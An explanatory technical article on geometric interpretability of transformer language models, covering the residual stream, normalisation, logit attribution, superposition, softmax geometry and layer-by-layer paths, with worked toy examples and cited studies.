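# Geometric methods for interpreting how transformers map token embeddings to output distributions

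## How does a transformer turn a token into a probability distribution?

Geometric interpretability is the study of language models through the geometry of the vectors inside them. Most large language models are transformers, which represent each piece of text as a list of numbers, revise that list over many layers, and turn the final version into probabilities for the next piece of text. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so a researcher can ask where the point starts, which way each layer moves it, and where it has to end up for the model to output a given word. The field is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow.

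### From token to residual stream

A transformer processes text as tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can handle. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate a whole text, a program repeatedly picks a token from this probability distribution, appends it, and runs the model again.

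A transformer first looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix W_E, which has one vector per vocabulary token. Every occurrence of "bank" therefore starts from the same vector, whether the text is about rivers or money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and 2,880 entries in each vector. The larger model has 36 layers.

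After the lookup, the model keeps one running vector at each token position, and its layers change that vector only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) formalised this view and called the running vector the residual stream. The paper treats the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. That result stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

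Each layer consists of two blocks, an attention block and then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). If h is the residual stream vector, both blocks follow the same rule:

h ← h + Block(RMSNorm(h))

RMSNorm rescales the vector before the block reads it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry. The formula is

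RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d).

Here g is a learned list of gains, one per entry, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Without the gains, the result is √d · h/‖h‖, so every vector keeps its direction but is rescaled to lie on a sphere of radius √d. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid centred on the origin. An analyst can easily absorb the gains into the next matrix, but the division by rms(h) is harder to handle, as discussed below.

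### What the two blocks add

An attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss. Heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head has two separable halves. The QK half (query and key) determines where the head reads. It takes the dot product of a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position (and from the current one), and a softmax, defined below, turns these scores into weights α that sum to 1. The OV half (output and value) determines what the head copies from the positions it reads. With x_j for the normalised vector at position j, the head's output at position t is

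Σ_j α_tj · W_O W_V x_j.

The token an attention head attends to can differ from the token its output promotes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes a question whose answer, "Yuki", must be inferred from the meaning of a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add a vector that points towards "Yuki". Anyone who looked only at the attention weights would miss the head's contribution to the answer.

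The MLP block works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d dimensions. The entries of the intermediate vector are called neurons. Neuron i has an activation a_i and a fixed output vector v_i, and the block adds Σ_i a_i v_i to the stream. Many recent models use a gated version, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms computed from the normalised vector. gpt-oss also splits each MLP block into "experts", of which only four run for a given token. In both cases, the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

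Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons are special axes, called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give a model that behaves identically. This ignores normalisation gains, which they fold into the matrices. So there is no reason to expect an individual entry of a residual vector to mean anything by itself, and researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead.

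After the last layer the model applies RMSNorm once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row gives one score, the token's logit:

z_i = w_i · RMSNorm(h_final).

The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio of token i's probability to token j's is exp(z_i − z_j).

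### The sum, and a three-token example

Because layers only add, the final vector is a plain sum. Writing e for the embedding, and a_l and m_l for the updates from the attention and MLP blocks of layer l,

h_final = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L.

Each attention update can be split further into a sum over heads, and each head's output into a sum over positions. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick counts about eight million such attention terms for Llama 3 8B on an input of 8,192 tokens. The embedding term is simple to interpret. In a model with no layers, the logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token, so the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack". A term of this kind still contributes to the logits in larger models.

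A toy model with two dimensions, three tokens and no normalisation illustrates the arithmetic. The unembedding vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The embedding is (0.5, 1), an attention block adds (1.5, −0.5), and an MLP block adds (0, 0.5), for a sum of (2, 1). The dot products of this sum with the unembedding vectors are the logits: 2 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C. Their exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 0.050, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005.

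The logit of A exceeds that of B by (w_A − w_B) · h = (1, −1) · h. Since h is the sum of the embedding and the two updates, we can compute each one's contribution to this difference separately. The embedding contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the attention update 1.5 + 0.5 = +2.0, and the MLP update 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which add up to 1. The embedding alone would give B the higher logit, and the attention update reverses that.

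This method is direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as measuring the direct effect of single components on the output. It leaves out indirect effects, such as those of a layer 3 head that matters a great deal because an MLP in layer 10 reads its output.

Even so, the scores can help identify components that matter. Gema and colleagues scored heads by how far their output pointed along the answer token's unembedding vector, comparing the relevant passage with the rest of the text. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads in the model Qwen3-8B reduced ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 0.401 to 0.000 on a benchmark that requires understanding the relevant passage's meaning. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, based on attention and literal copying, reduced it only to 0.292. On Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention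 weight alone did more damage than disabling the 20 top-scoring heads. In the two models where the researchers compared the score with a causal test, the two methods' top ten heads had only two or three in common. The score seems better at finding a group of heads that matters than at ranking single heads.

### Why the split is only approximate

In a real model, the final RMSNorm sits between the sum and the logits. Its divisor depends on the whole sum, so removing one component changes the scale of all the others. The usual workaround is to treat rms(h_final) from the actual run as a constant, which makes the contributions add up exactly to the logit. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses this to study prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. It finds that the MLP blocks in every late layer raise the forbidden word's logit, whether or not the model goes on to use the word.

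A decomposition can add up exactly and still be wrong about what each part does. The toy example shows this once RMSNorm is restored with all gains set to 1. The last column gives how much the full model's A-minus-B difference falls when each row's component is removed from the final sum.

| Component | Update | No normalisation | Divisor held fixed | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −0.32 | −0.78 |
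| Attention | (1.5, −0.5) | +2.0 | +1.26 | +1.53 |
| MLP | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Total of the column | (2, 1) | +1.0 | +0.63 | +0.35 |

The normalised model's difference is 0.63. Holding the divisor fixed gives effects that add up to this difference, up to rounding, but it understates the embedding's effect by more than half. The true individual effects do not add up to 0.63.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the same gap in GPT-2 Small, an early, small model that uses LayerNorm. Over 1,000 text sequences, the attribution for an attention head differed from its true direct effect by 49% of the average effect size. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor instead of the real one. This necessarily reduced the error to zero, and the models lost little predictive accuracy. The division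 therefore seems dispensable in GPT-2 models, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters, but removing it doesn't help someone who has to study a model with its normalisation in place.

The split can wrongly credit a component that has no effect on the output. Suppose a component added (2, 1) to a stream that was already at (2, 1). The result, (4, 2), points in the same direction, so RMSNorm gives the same output and no probability changes, but the split would still assign that component half of the logit. *READ* (2026) examines this error in a video classifier and finds that 32–44% of the readout direction lies along the stream and so cannot affect the output. Correcting for this once, at the final state, is not enough because each block can move the stream a long way. At the median, a block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. These figures come from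 a different kind of model, but the geometry is the same in any network that normalises before its readout.

### Directions in a large space

A direction is a line through the origin, usually given as a vector u of length 1. The projection of h onto u is the dot product h · u, which measures how far h extends along that line. A token's logit is therefore the projection of h onto the token's unembedding direction, multiplied by the length of the unembedding vector. Cosine similarity, (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖), divides the dot product by both lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite vectors through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The toy model's final vector (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with A, 0.45 with B and −0.95 with C.

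Several directions together span a subspace, a flat region through the origin, like a plane in ordinary space. To project a vector onto a subspace, one adds up the vector's components along perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Subspaces come up in transformers because each attention head has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream it writes to. In gpt-oss, a head has 64 dimensions and the stream has 2,880, so the head's output always lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Two heads can easily write to subspaces that hardly overlap.

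Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to look for structure in activation vectors when nobody knows which directions matter. It subtracts the average from a large set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Projecting the vectors onto the first two or three makes it possible to plot them. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, warn that PCA captures only linear structure, assumes that high-variance directions are meaningful, and can let a few very long vectors dominate the result. Transformers do produce such vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and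 the Sink*, traced how early blocks in Llama and Qwen models add extreme values to a few vector entries at a few tokens, and how these values stay in the residual stream until late blocks cancel them.

PCA has a further limit, which is that it returns at most d directions, all perpendicular. A model may need more. Language involves a great many features, meaning properties of the input such as its language, its sentiment or the person it is about, and the number plausibly exceeds a few thousand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a small network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, it kept more than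 two, along directions that overlapped. This is superposition. The price is interference: if the stream is a sum of feature directions, h = Σ_i x_i u_i, then reading feature j gives

h · u_j = x_j + Σ_{i≠j} x_i (u_i · u_j),

and the second term is noise from the other active features. Rare features seldom collide, and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of noise.

Random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so features stored along them interfere less than intuition from two or three dimensions suggests. If u is a fixed unit vector and v is a random one, we can rotate the axes so that u lies along the first, which makes the cosine between them v₁, the first entry of v. Its average is zero by symmetry. The squares of v's d entries sum to 1 and all have the same average, so v₁² averages 1/d and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is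 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within one degree of a right angle. The probability of a cosine beyond ±0.1 is roughly one in seven billion, so among 100,000 random directions, which form about five billion pairs, we would expect fewer than one pair to overlap that much. With 50 features active at strength 1 along random directions, the interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of about √(50/4,096), or 0.11.

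Directions in trained models are not random, so these figures are only a baseline. Some overlap is unavoidable, however, because each token needs its own vector and there are more tokens than dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known bound on this overlap. Among n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, at least one pair has a cosine with absolute value at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For the 201,088 unembedding vectors of gpt-oss in 2,880 dimensions, the bound is about 0.0185, almost exactly 1/√d. The paper reports strong superposition in four families of open models. It is an empirical question whether models also store abstract concepts in superposition, and the answer depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features are directions.

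### What a geometric explanation is meant to deliver

*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes a transformer as moving a "word particle" across the surface of a sphere, from the region of the current token to the region of the next. McCormick says of the vector that the model has to "shove it around through vocabulary space" until it resembles the predicted word, or more precisely, until its dot products with all the words give the right distribution. Both describe the process as a whole, but an explanation of a particular prediction should identify the directions, subspaces or curves that carry the relevant information, state which components moved the vector along them and by how much, and relate the vector's final position to the output probabilities.

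An explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the computation. In the unnormalised toy model, the attention update contributed +2 on the A-minus-B scale, and the other two parts contributed −0.5 each. Removing the attention update leaves the vector at (0.5, 1.5), where B wins, as these contributions imply. The path of a single vector doesn't show why the head wrote (1.5, −0.5), because that depends on vectors at other positions and on how the head weighted them.

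## How does the final vector fix the output distribution?

The last step of a transformer depends on a single vector. Once the model has computed x = RMSNorm(h_final) at the current position, only the fixed unembedding matrix W_U and the softmax remain. Each logit is z_i = w_i · x, so the log-odds of two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are

log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · x.

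It is convenient to fold the gains of RMSNorm into W_U. Then x has length √d for every input, and only its direction varies.

### The region where each token wins

Tokens i and j are equally likely where (w_i − w_j) · x = 0. This equation defines a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it sits in. It passes through the origin at right angles to w_i − w_j. Token i is the most likely where x lies on i's side of every hyperplane between i and another token. That region is a convex cone, which means it contains the line segment between any two of its points and every positive multiple of each point.

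In the three-token example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), three rays from the origin divide the plane. A and B tie along (1, 1), A and C along (1, −2), and B and C along (−2, 1). The point (2, 1) lies in A's region, between the first two rays.

Because the regions are cones, lengthening x never changes which token is most likely. Without normalisation, it would still raise that token's probability. Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2), for example, would raise A's probability from 0.727 to 0.881. A final RMSNorm removes this effect, so only a change in x's direction can raise the top token's probability, and the log-odds between tokens i and j cannot exceed √d · ‖w_i − w_j‖.

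Some tokens may have no region. If a token's unembedding vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be higher than all of them. For example, a fourth token at (0.2, 0.1) would receive some probability but could never be the single most likely token.

Halfway along the straight line from x₀ to x₁, all log-odds are the averages of their values at the two ends, so each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the ends. Suppose that one context gives "Paris" 0.699, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.3, and that another swaps the probabilities of the two cities. At the midpoint, "the" has a probability of 0.85 and each city only 0.075. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) report this effect in a language model, where "the" and "called" gained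 probability at the expense of the city names. They compare it to a logical AND, since a token needs enough probability at both ends to be likely at the midpoint.

### Changes that leave the output alone

Adding the same constant to every logit is the only change to the logits that leaves the probabilities unchanged. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) describes softmax as one-to-one once this constant is fixed, for example by requiring the logits to sum to zero. The centred logit of token i is then log p_i minus the average of log p_j over the vocabulary. Anyone with the full list of probabilities can therefore recover the centred logits exactly. If they also know W_U, they can usually recover x, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than x has dimensions.

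The same freedom applies to the unembedding vectors. Adding one vector v to every row of W_U adds v · x to every logit and changes no probability. A single token's logit, or the cosine between x and a single unembedding vector, therefore depends on an arbitrary offset, but the differences between two tokens' logits and between their unembedding vectors do not.

The choice of coordinates is also arbitrary. For any invertible matrix M, replacing x with Mx and W_U with W_U M⁻¹ leaves the logits unchanged. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses both freedoms to move contexts and tokens into a shared space with the causal inner product, a dot product designed for concepts. In the toy example, stretching the first axis tenfold turns x into (20, 1) and the unembedding vectors into (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.1, −1). The logits are still 2, 1 and −3,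 but the cosine between x and B falls from 0.45 to 0.05. A rotation would preserve it. So the model's predictions do not determine the angles and distances between its activations.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten models of several architectures on the same set of contexts. For each model, Picozzi measured how far apart the contexts were in next-token distribution and in activations. The output distances had an average rank correlation of 0.88 across models, compared with 0.62 for mid-layer activation distances. Some of this gap is expected, because all the models learned to predict similar text and accurate predictions of the same text have to resemble each other. The 0.62 is perhaps more surprising, because nothing about the models' behaviour forces their activation distances to agree.

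### Measuring a change in the output

If Euclidean distance is the wrong measure, what should replace it? The standard way to compare a distribution p with another distribution q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i). It is zero when the two agree, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. To see how it depends on x, write the softmax as log p_i = w_i · x − Λ(x), where Λ(x) = log Σ_j exp(w_j · x). If x moves to x + δ, substitution gives

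KL = Λ(x + δ) − Λ(x) − w̄ · δ, where w̄ = Σ_i p_i w_i.

The vector w̄ is the average unembedding vector under the current prediction, and it is also the gradient of Λ. The divergence is therefore the gap between Λ and its tangent plane at x. For a small move, the second derivatives of Λ determine that gap:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U.

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax in the coordinates of x. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. So δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes w_i · δ, with each token weighted by its probability. A move δ therefore affects the prediction if it changes the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts.

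At (2, 1) in the toy example, still without normalisation, F has diagonal entries of 0.210 and 0.204 and off-diagonal entries of −0.185. Two moves of equal length then have very different effects:

| Move δ | Logit changes (A, B, C) | New probabilities (A, B, C) | Exact KL (nats) | ½ δᵀFδ | δᵀW_UᵀW_Uδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | +0.1, +0.1, −0.2 | 0.728, 0.268, 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
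| (0.1, −0.1) | +0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.765, 0.230, 0.005 | 0.0038 | 0.0039 | 0.02 |

The first move raises A and B equally and lowers only the probability of C, which was half a percent. The second changes the odds between A and B, the two likely candidates, and its KL divergence is almost twenty times as large.

The same measure can be applied to a residual vector h earlier in the network. The Jacobian J gives the first-order change in x caused by a small change in h, so the metric on h is JᵀFJ. If only the final RMSNorm lies between h and x, this metric is zero for any change along h itself, because such a change affects only the length of h, which RMSNorm removes. Picozzi tested the formula by perturbing activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured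 to predicted KL was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224, so the approximation is good for small changes.

For larger changes, the metric was an improvement on average, but not in every case. Wang and colleagues added vectors to activations to change the form of a verb, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens moved. When the intended change was the same size, a version of their method that used ordinary Euclidean geometry disturbed the unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The last two figures cover only early and middle layers. The Euclidean version did better in 13–30% of cases.

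### A simpler metric

Some work on paths through the layers replaces F with W_UᵀW_U, a metric that measures the sum of the squared logit changes. *Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) uses it to measure the length and curvature of a model's path, but presents it as capturing meaningful changes in token probabilities. The metric's advantages are that it is the same at every point, takes little compute, and transforms correctly when the coordinates change.

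However, W_UᵀW_U ignores the current probabilities. In the table above, it ranks the two moves in the wrong order because it counts the large change to C's logit in full, although C was never likely. In a real vocabulary, tokens with negligible probabilities can dominate the sum because nearly all tokens are of this kind. The simpler metric also counts a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the output. (The toy example avoids this problem because its three unembedding vectors sum to zero.) The two metrics agree, up to a scale factor, only if all tokens are equally likely and the unembedding vectors are centred. Applied at an earlier layer, W_UᵀW_U also leaves out the effect of the remaining layers. A long path under this metric need not mean that the prediction changed much.

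### Distributions that no vector can produce

W_U turns d numbers into a logit for every token, which limits the distributions a model can produce. A matrix whose rows are the logit vectors for many contexts has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent. In gpt-oss, the centred logits always lie in a subspace of at most 2,880 dimensions within a 201,087-dimensional space. Yang and colleagues described this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. They argued that a model could not match natural language exactly if the true log-probabilities needed more dimensions than the model had.

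In a one-dimensional model with unembedding values of 1 for token A, 0 for B and −1 for C, the log-odds of A over B always equal those of B over C. So p_B² = p_A p_C, which limits B's probability to at most one third in any context.

Theoretical results from 2026 suggest that the limit is milder in practice than this example implies. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This is plausible because the unembedding vectors can all be placed on a circle. Each token is then the most likely one when x points into its wedge of the circle, and a longer x makes it more likely still. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the argument to the top m tokens and finds that even a random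 unembedding matrix can give accurate probabilities to a rather large number of them.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the bottleneck on real text. For about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models, Izzo counted which tokens followed each string, then fitted logits to the resulting distributions with rank 2,560, the rank available to the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fit came far closer to the counts than even the largest trained model did. The comparison favors the fit, which could use a separate vector for each string, while a transformer has to compute its vector from the text. Izzo also leaves open whether the result would hold for a much larger sample. But for these strings, the rank limit can't have kept the models from matching the data.

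The bottleneck may do more harm during training. The gradient, which indicates how the logits should change, passes back through W_U to reach the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm is lost at this step in five model families. They also trained models with the same 4,096-dimensional transformer but different limits on the rank of the output step. The full-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion.

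A second experiment helps separate slow learning from a limit on what the model can express, which that comparison alone can't do. Godey and Artzi trained a 576-dimensional model on a made-up language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. The model has more than enough dimensions for this task, yet learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. At the largest vocabulary, 131,072 symbols, no learning rate they tried worked properly.

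### Low rank beyond the next token

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank in a matrix where W_U does not impose it. Each row stands for a "history", the beginning of a text, and each column for a continuation together with a candidate next token. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after the history and the continuation. If the matrix has low rank, a short list of numbers per history is enough to predict the model's logits after many continuations.

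In most of the models tested, the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components, from strongest to weakest) fell roughly as i^(−α), where i is the position in that order and α is slightly above 1/2. For OLMo-7b, α was 0.536. The threshold is 1/2 because at that value the squared singular values shrink as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit as the matrix grows. When α is above 1/2, some fixed rank is enough for any given relative accuracy, however large the matrix becomes. An untrained model had an exponent of 0.374, and the structure appeared early in training.

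An exponent this close to the threshold is weak evidence on its own. If an infinite matrix followed the power law exactly at 0.536, its best rank-500 approximation would still miss about 60% of its total squared size. Golowich and colleagues provided more convincing evidence by using the structure to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts, then sampled each new token from the same combination of those prompts' logits. The results were closer to the model's own distribution than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context, even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense. However, to find the weights, they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by various continuations.

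### Confidence and the directions that W_U barely uses

GPT-2 Small does not use all its dimensions for its predictions, even though it has far fewer dimensions than tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero for about a dozen of its 768 directions. A vector along one of these directions has almost no effect on any logit. Yet a few neurons in the last MLP block, known as entropy neurons, have large output vectors that lie almost entirely in the subspace these directions span.

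These neurons act through the final normalisation. Suppose the toy model has a third dimension in which all three unembedding vectors are zero, and RMSNorm is restored with gains of 1. The vector (2, 1, 0) gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.675, 0.311 and 0.014. If a neuron adds 3 in the third dimension, the divisor grows from 1.29 to 2.16 and every logit shrinks by the same factor. The probabilities become 0.579, 0.364 and 0.057. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy (−Σ_i p_i log p_i, a measure of how spread out a distribution is) rises from 0.69 to 0.85 nats. Direct logit attribution with a fixed divisor would give this neuron a contribution of zero, and F would also give zero to a move in the third dimension of x. The full metric JᵀFJ detects the effect at (2, 1, 3) because J includes the normalisation.

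Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by setting neurons to their average activation, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the divisor made little difference to the effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, it changed the effect substantially, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it. The researchers found similar neurons in five model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

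The neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. This neuron is especially active in repeated text, where the model can copy the next token from the first occurrence and becomes very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation during the repetition at its average from before it, entropy fell by up to 70%. They also identified "token frequency neurons", which change confidence directly through the logits by moving the output distribution towards or away from overall token frequencies.

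Removing the normalisation is a stronger test. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to run with a fixed divisor, after which disabling the three main entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. The model's predictions also had lower average entropy (2.53 nats instead of 2.86), and the model was overconfident. Baroni and colleagues suspect that this is only partly because the neurons no longer have an effect.

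Later work found entropy neurons, or the directions they use, in newer models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have nearly the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so a change in confidence between the two versions probably comes from something else. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions. Removing some of the directions that W_U barely uses changed the output's entropy, and the effect of one pair shrank substantially when they froze the RMSNorm divisor. Other directions in the same subspace had hardly any effect on entropy and may carry signals unrelated to confidence.

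## What path does a representation take through the layers?

The embedding and the stream after each layer are running totals that form a path, and the last one determines the output. In the three-token example, the path runs from (0.5, 1) to (2, 0.5) to (2, 1). Most measurements follow the path at the last input position, because the model computes the next token from that position's final vector.

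### Why the vectors get longer

If a layer adds δ to h, the squared length of the result is

‖h + δ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · δ + ‖δ‖².

When δ is perpendicular to h, the middle term is zero and the squared lengths add, as in Pythagoras's theorem. A stream of length 10 that receives a perpendicular update of length 3 grows to √109, or about 10.4. An update of the same length along h would increase the length to 13.

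Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream at every depth in eight models. But if an update is a tenth as long as the stream, a cosine of just 0.05 makes the middle term as large as ‖δ‖². So adding the squared lengths is accurate only when the cosine is much smaller than half the ratio of the update's length to the stream's.

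*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the stream's norm grows exponentially with depth, with the average in Llama-3.2-1B rising from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so some detail of this example must be wrong. Perpendicular updates of constant length would make the stream grow more and more slowly. Exponential growth requires updates that lengthen along with the stream. If each update is perpendicular to the stream and r times as long, each layer multiplies the norm by √(1 + r²). Lombardo and colleagues found that updates lengthen with depth, by up to ten times in the last layers.

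RMSNorm discards the stream's length, so an update's effect depends on how far it turns the stream. A perpendicular update of length 3 turns a stream of length 10 by 17°, but a stream of length 100 by less than 2°. Late layers therefore have to write longer vectors to turn the longer stream by the same angle. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes an architecture that removes each update's component along h, because that component lengthens the stream without turning it.

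### When does a path single out its own endpoint?

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how early a path becomes specific to its endpoint. They ran each of six models (Gemma-2B and 7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) on 1,024 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. A passage's endpoint is the last of these states, before the final normalisation. At any layer, the passage's competitor set contains the endpoints of other passages that are closer to its current state than its own endpoint is.

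A competitor is the final state of another passage, not a rival token, and two passages can easily have the same top token. Still, in all six models, other passages' endpoints tended to be farther from the original's in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) when their top token was less likely in the original passage. Cosine distance also rose with the KL divergence between the output distributions. This correlation was strongest in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 0.63, and weakest in Mistral-7B, at 0.25.

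The passage's own endpoint was closer than the average alternative from the first layer on, in every model and under both Euclidean and cosine distance. But many individual alternatives were even closer. Under Euclidean distance, five of the six models had hundreds of these closer alternatives for much of their depth.

Both can be true because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. If the alternatives point in random directions, their cosines with the current state average zero, so any positive cosine between the state and its own endpoint is above average. But in 4,096 dimensions, as calculated earlier, the random cosines have a standard deviation of 1/64. If the state's cosine with its own endpoint is also 1/64, about 16% of the alternatives, or 162 of 1,023, still have higher cosines. If it rises to 4/64, the expected number of alternatives with higher cosines is 0.03. The angle has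 only changed from 89.1° to 86.4°, so a sudden fall in that number does not imply a sudden turn in the path.

Real endpoints are spread unevenly over directions. Mudarisov and colleagues fitted several distributions to the endpoints, drew artificial alternatives from each distribution, and counted competitors along real paths. For Gemma-7B, the cosine competitor fractions were typically wrong by a factor of about 80 when the alternatives were spread evenly over all directions, and by a factor of about 1.3 when they were drawn from a fitted Gaussian and rescaled to unit length. The distribution of endpoints explains the counts, given the paths, but not why the paths go where they do.

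Early states tend to be closer to their true endpoint than to the alternatives, partly because the endpoint is a sum that includes the state after layer 1. If everything added later were perpendicular to that state, its cosine with the endpoint would equal its length divided by the endpoint's, which is positive even if the state holds nothing useful for the prediction. The last input token also contributes to this closeness. In a second sample, 36% of the alternatives that ended in the same token were competitors at the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 6% of those that ended in a different token. But the true endpoint was closer than the average same-token alternative in all six models, so the first layer already adds something specific to the passage.

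### How direction can improve while distance stays flat

Let r be the length of the current state, R the length of its endpoint, and c the cosine between them. Mudarisov and colleagues write the squared distance, in units of R², as

‖x − y‖² / R² = (r/R)² + 1 − 2(r/R)c.

A higher cosine reduces the distance, but a longer state can offset this reduction. If r/R always equals 2c, for example, the first and last terms cancel, so the distance stays at R even as c rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the angle between the state and the endpoint falls from 84° to 66°. The researchers observed such distance plateaus in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

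Perpendicular updates give a very similar result. Here c = r/R, so the formula reduces to 1 − (r/R)². A state that is 30% as long as its endpoint is still 95% of the full distance away, and one that is 60% as long is 80% away. If the norm grows exponentially, most of the decrease in distance must happen in the last few layers, whatever the model is computing.

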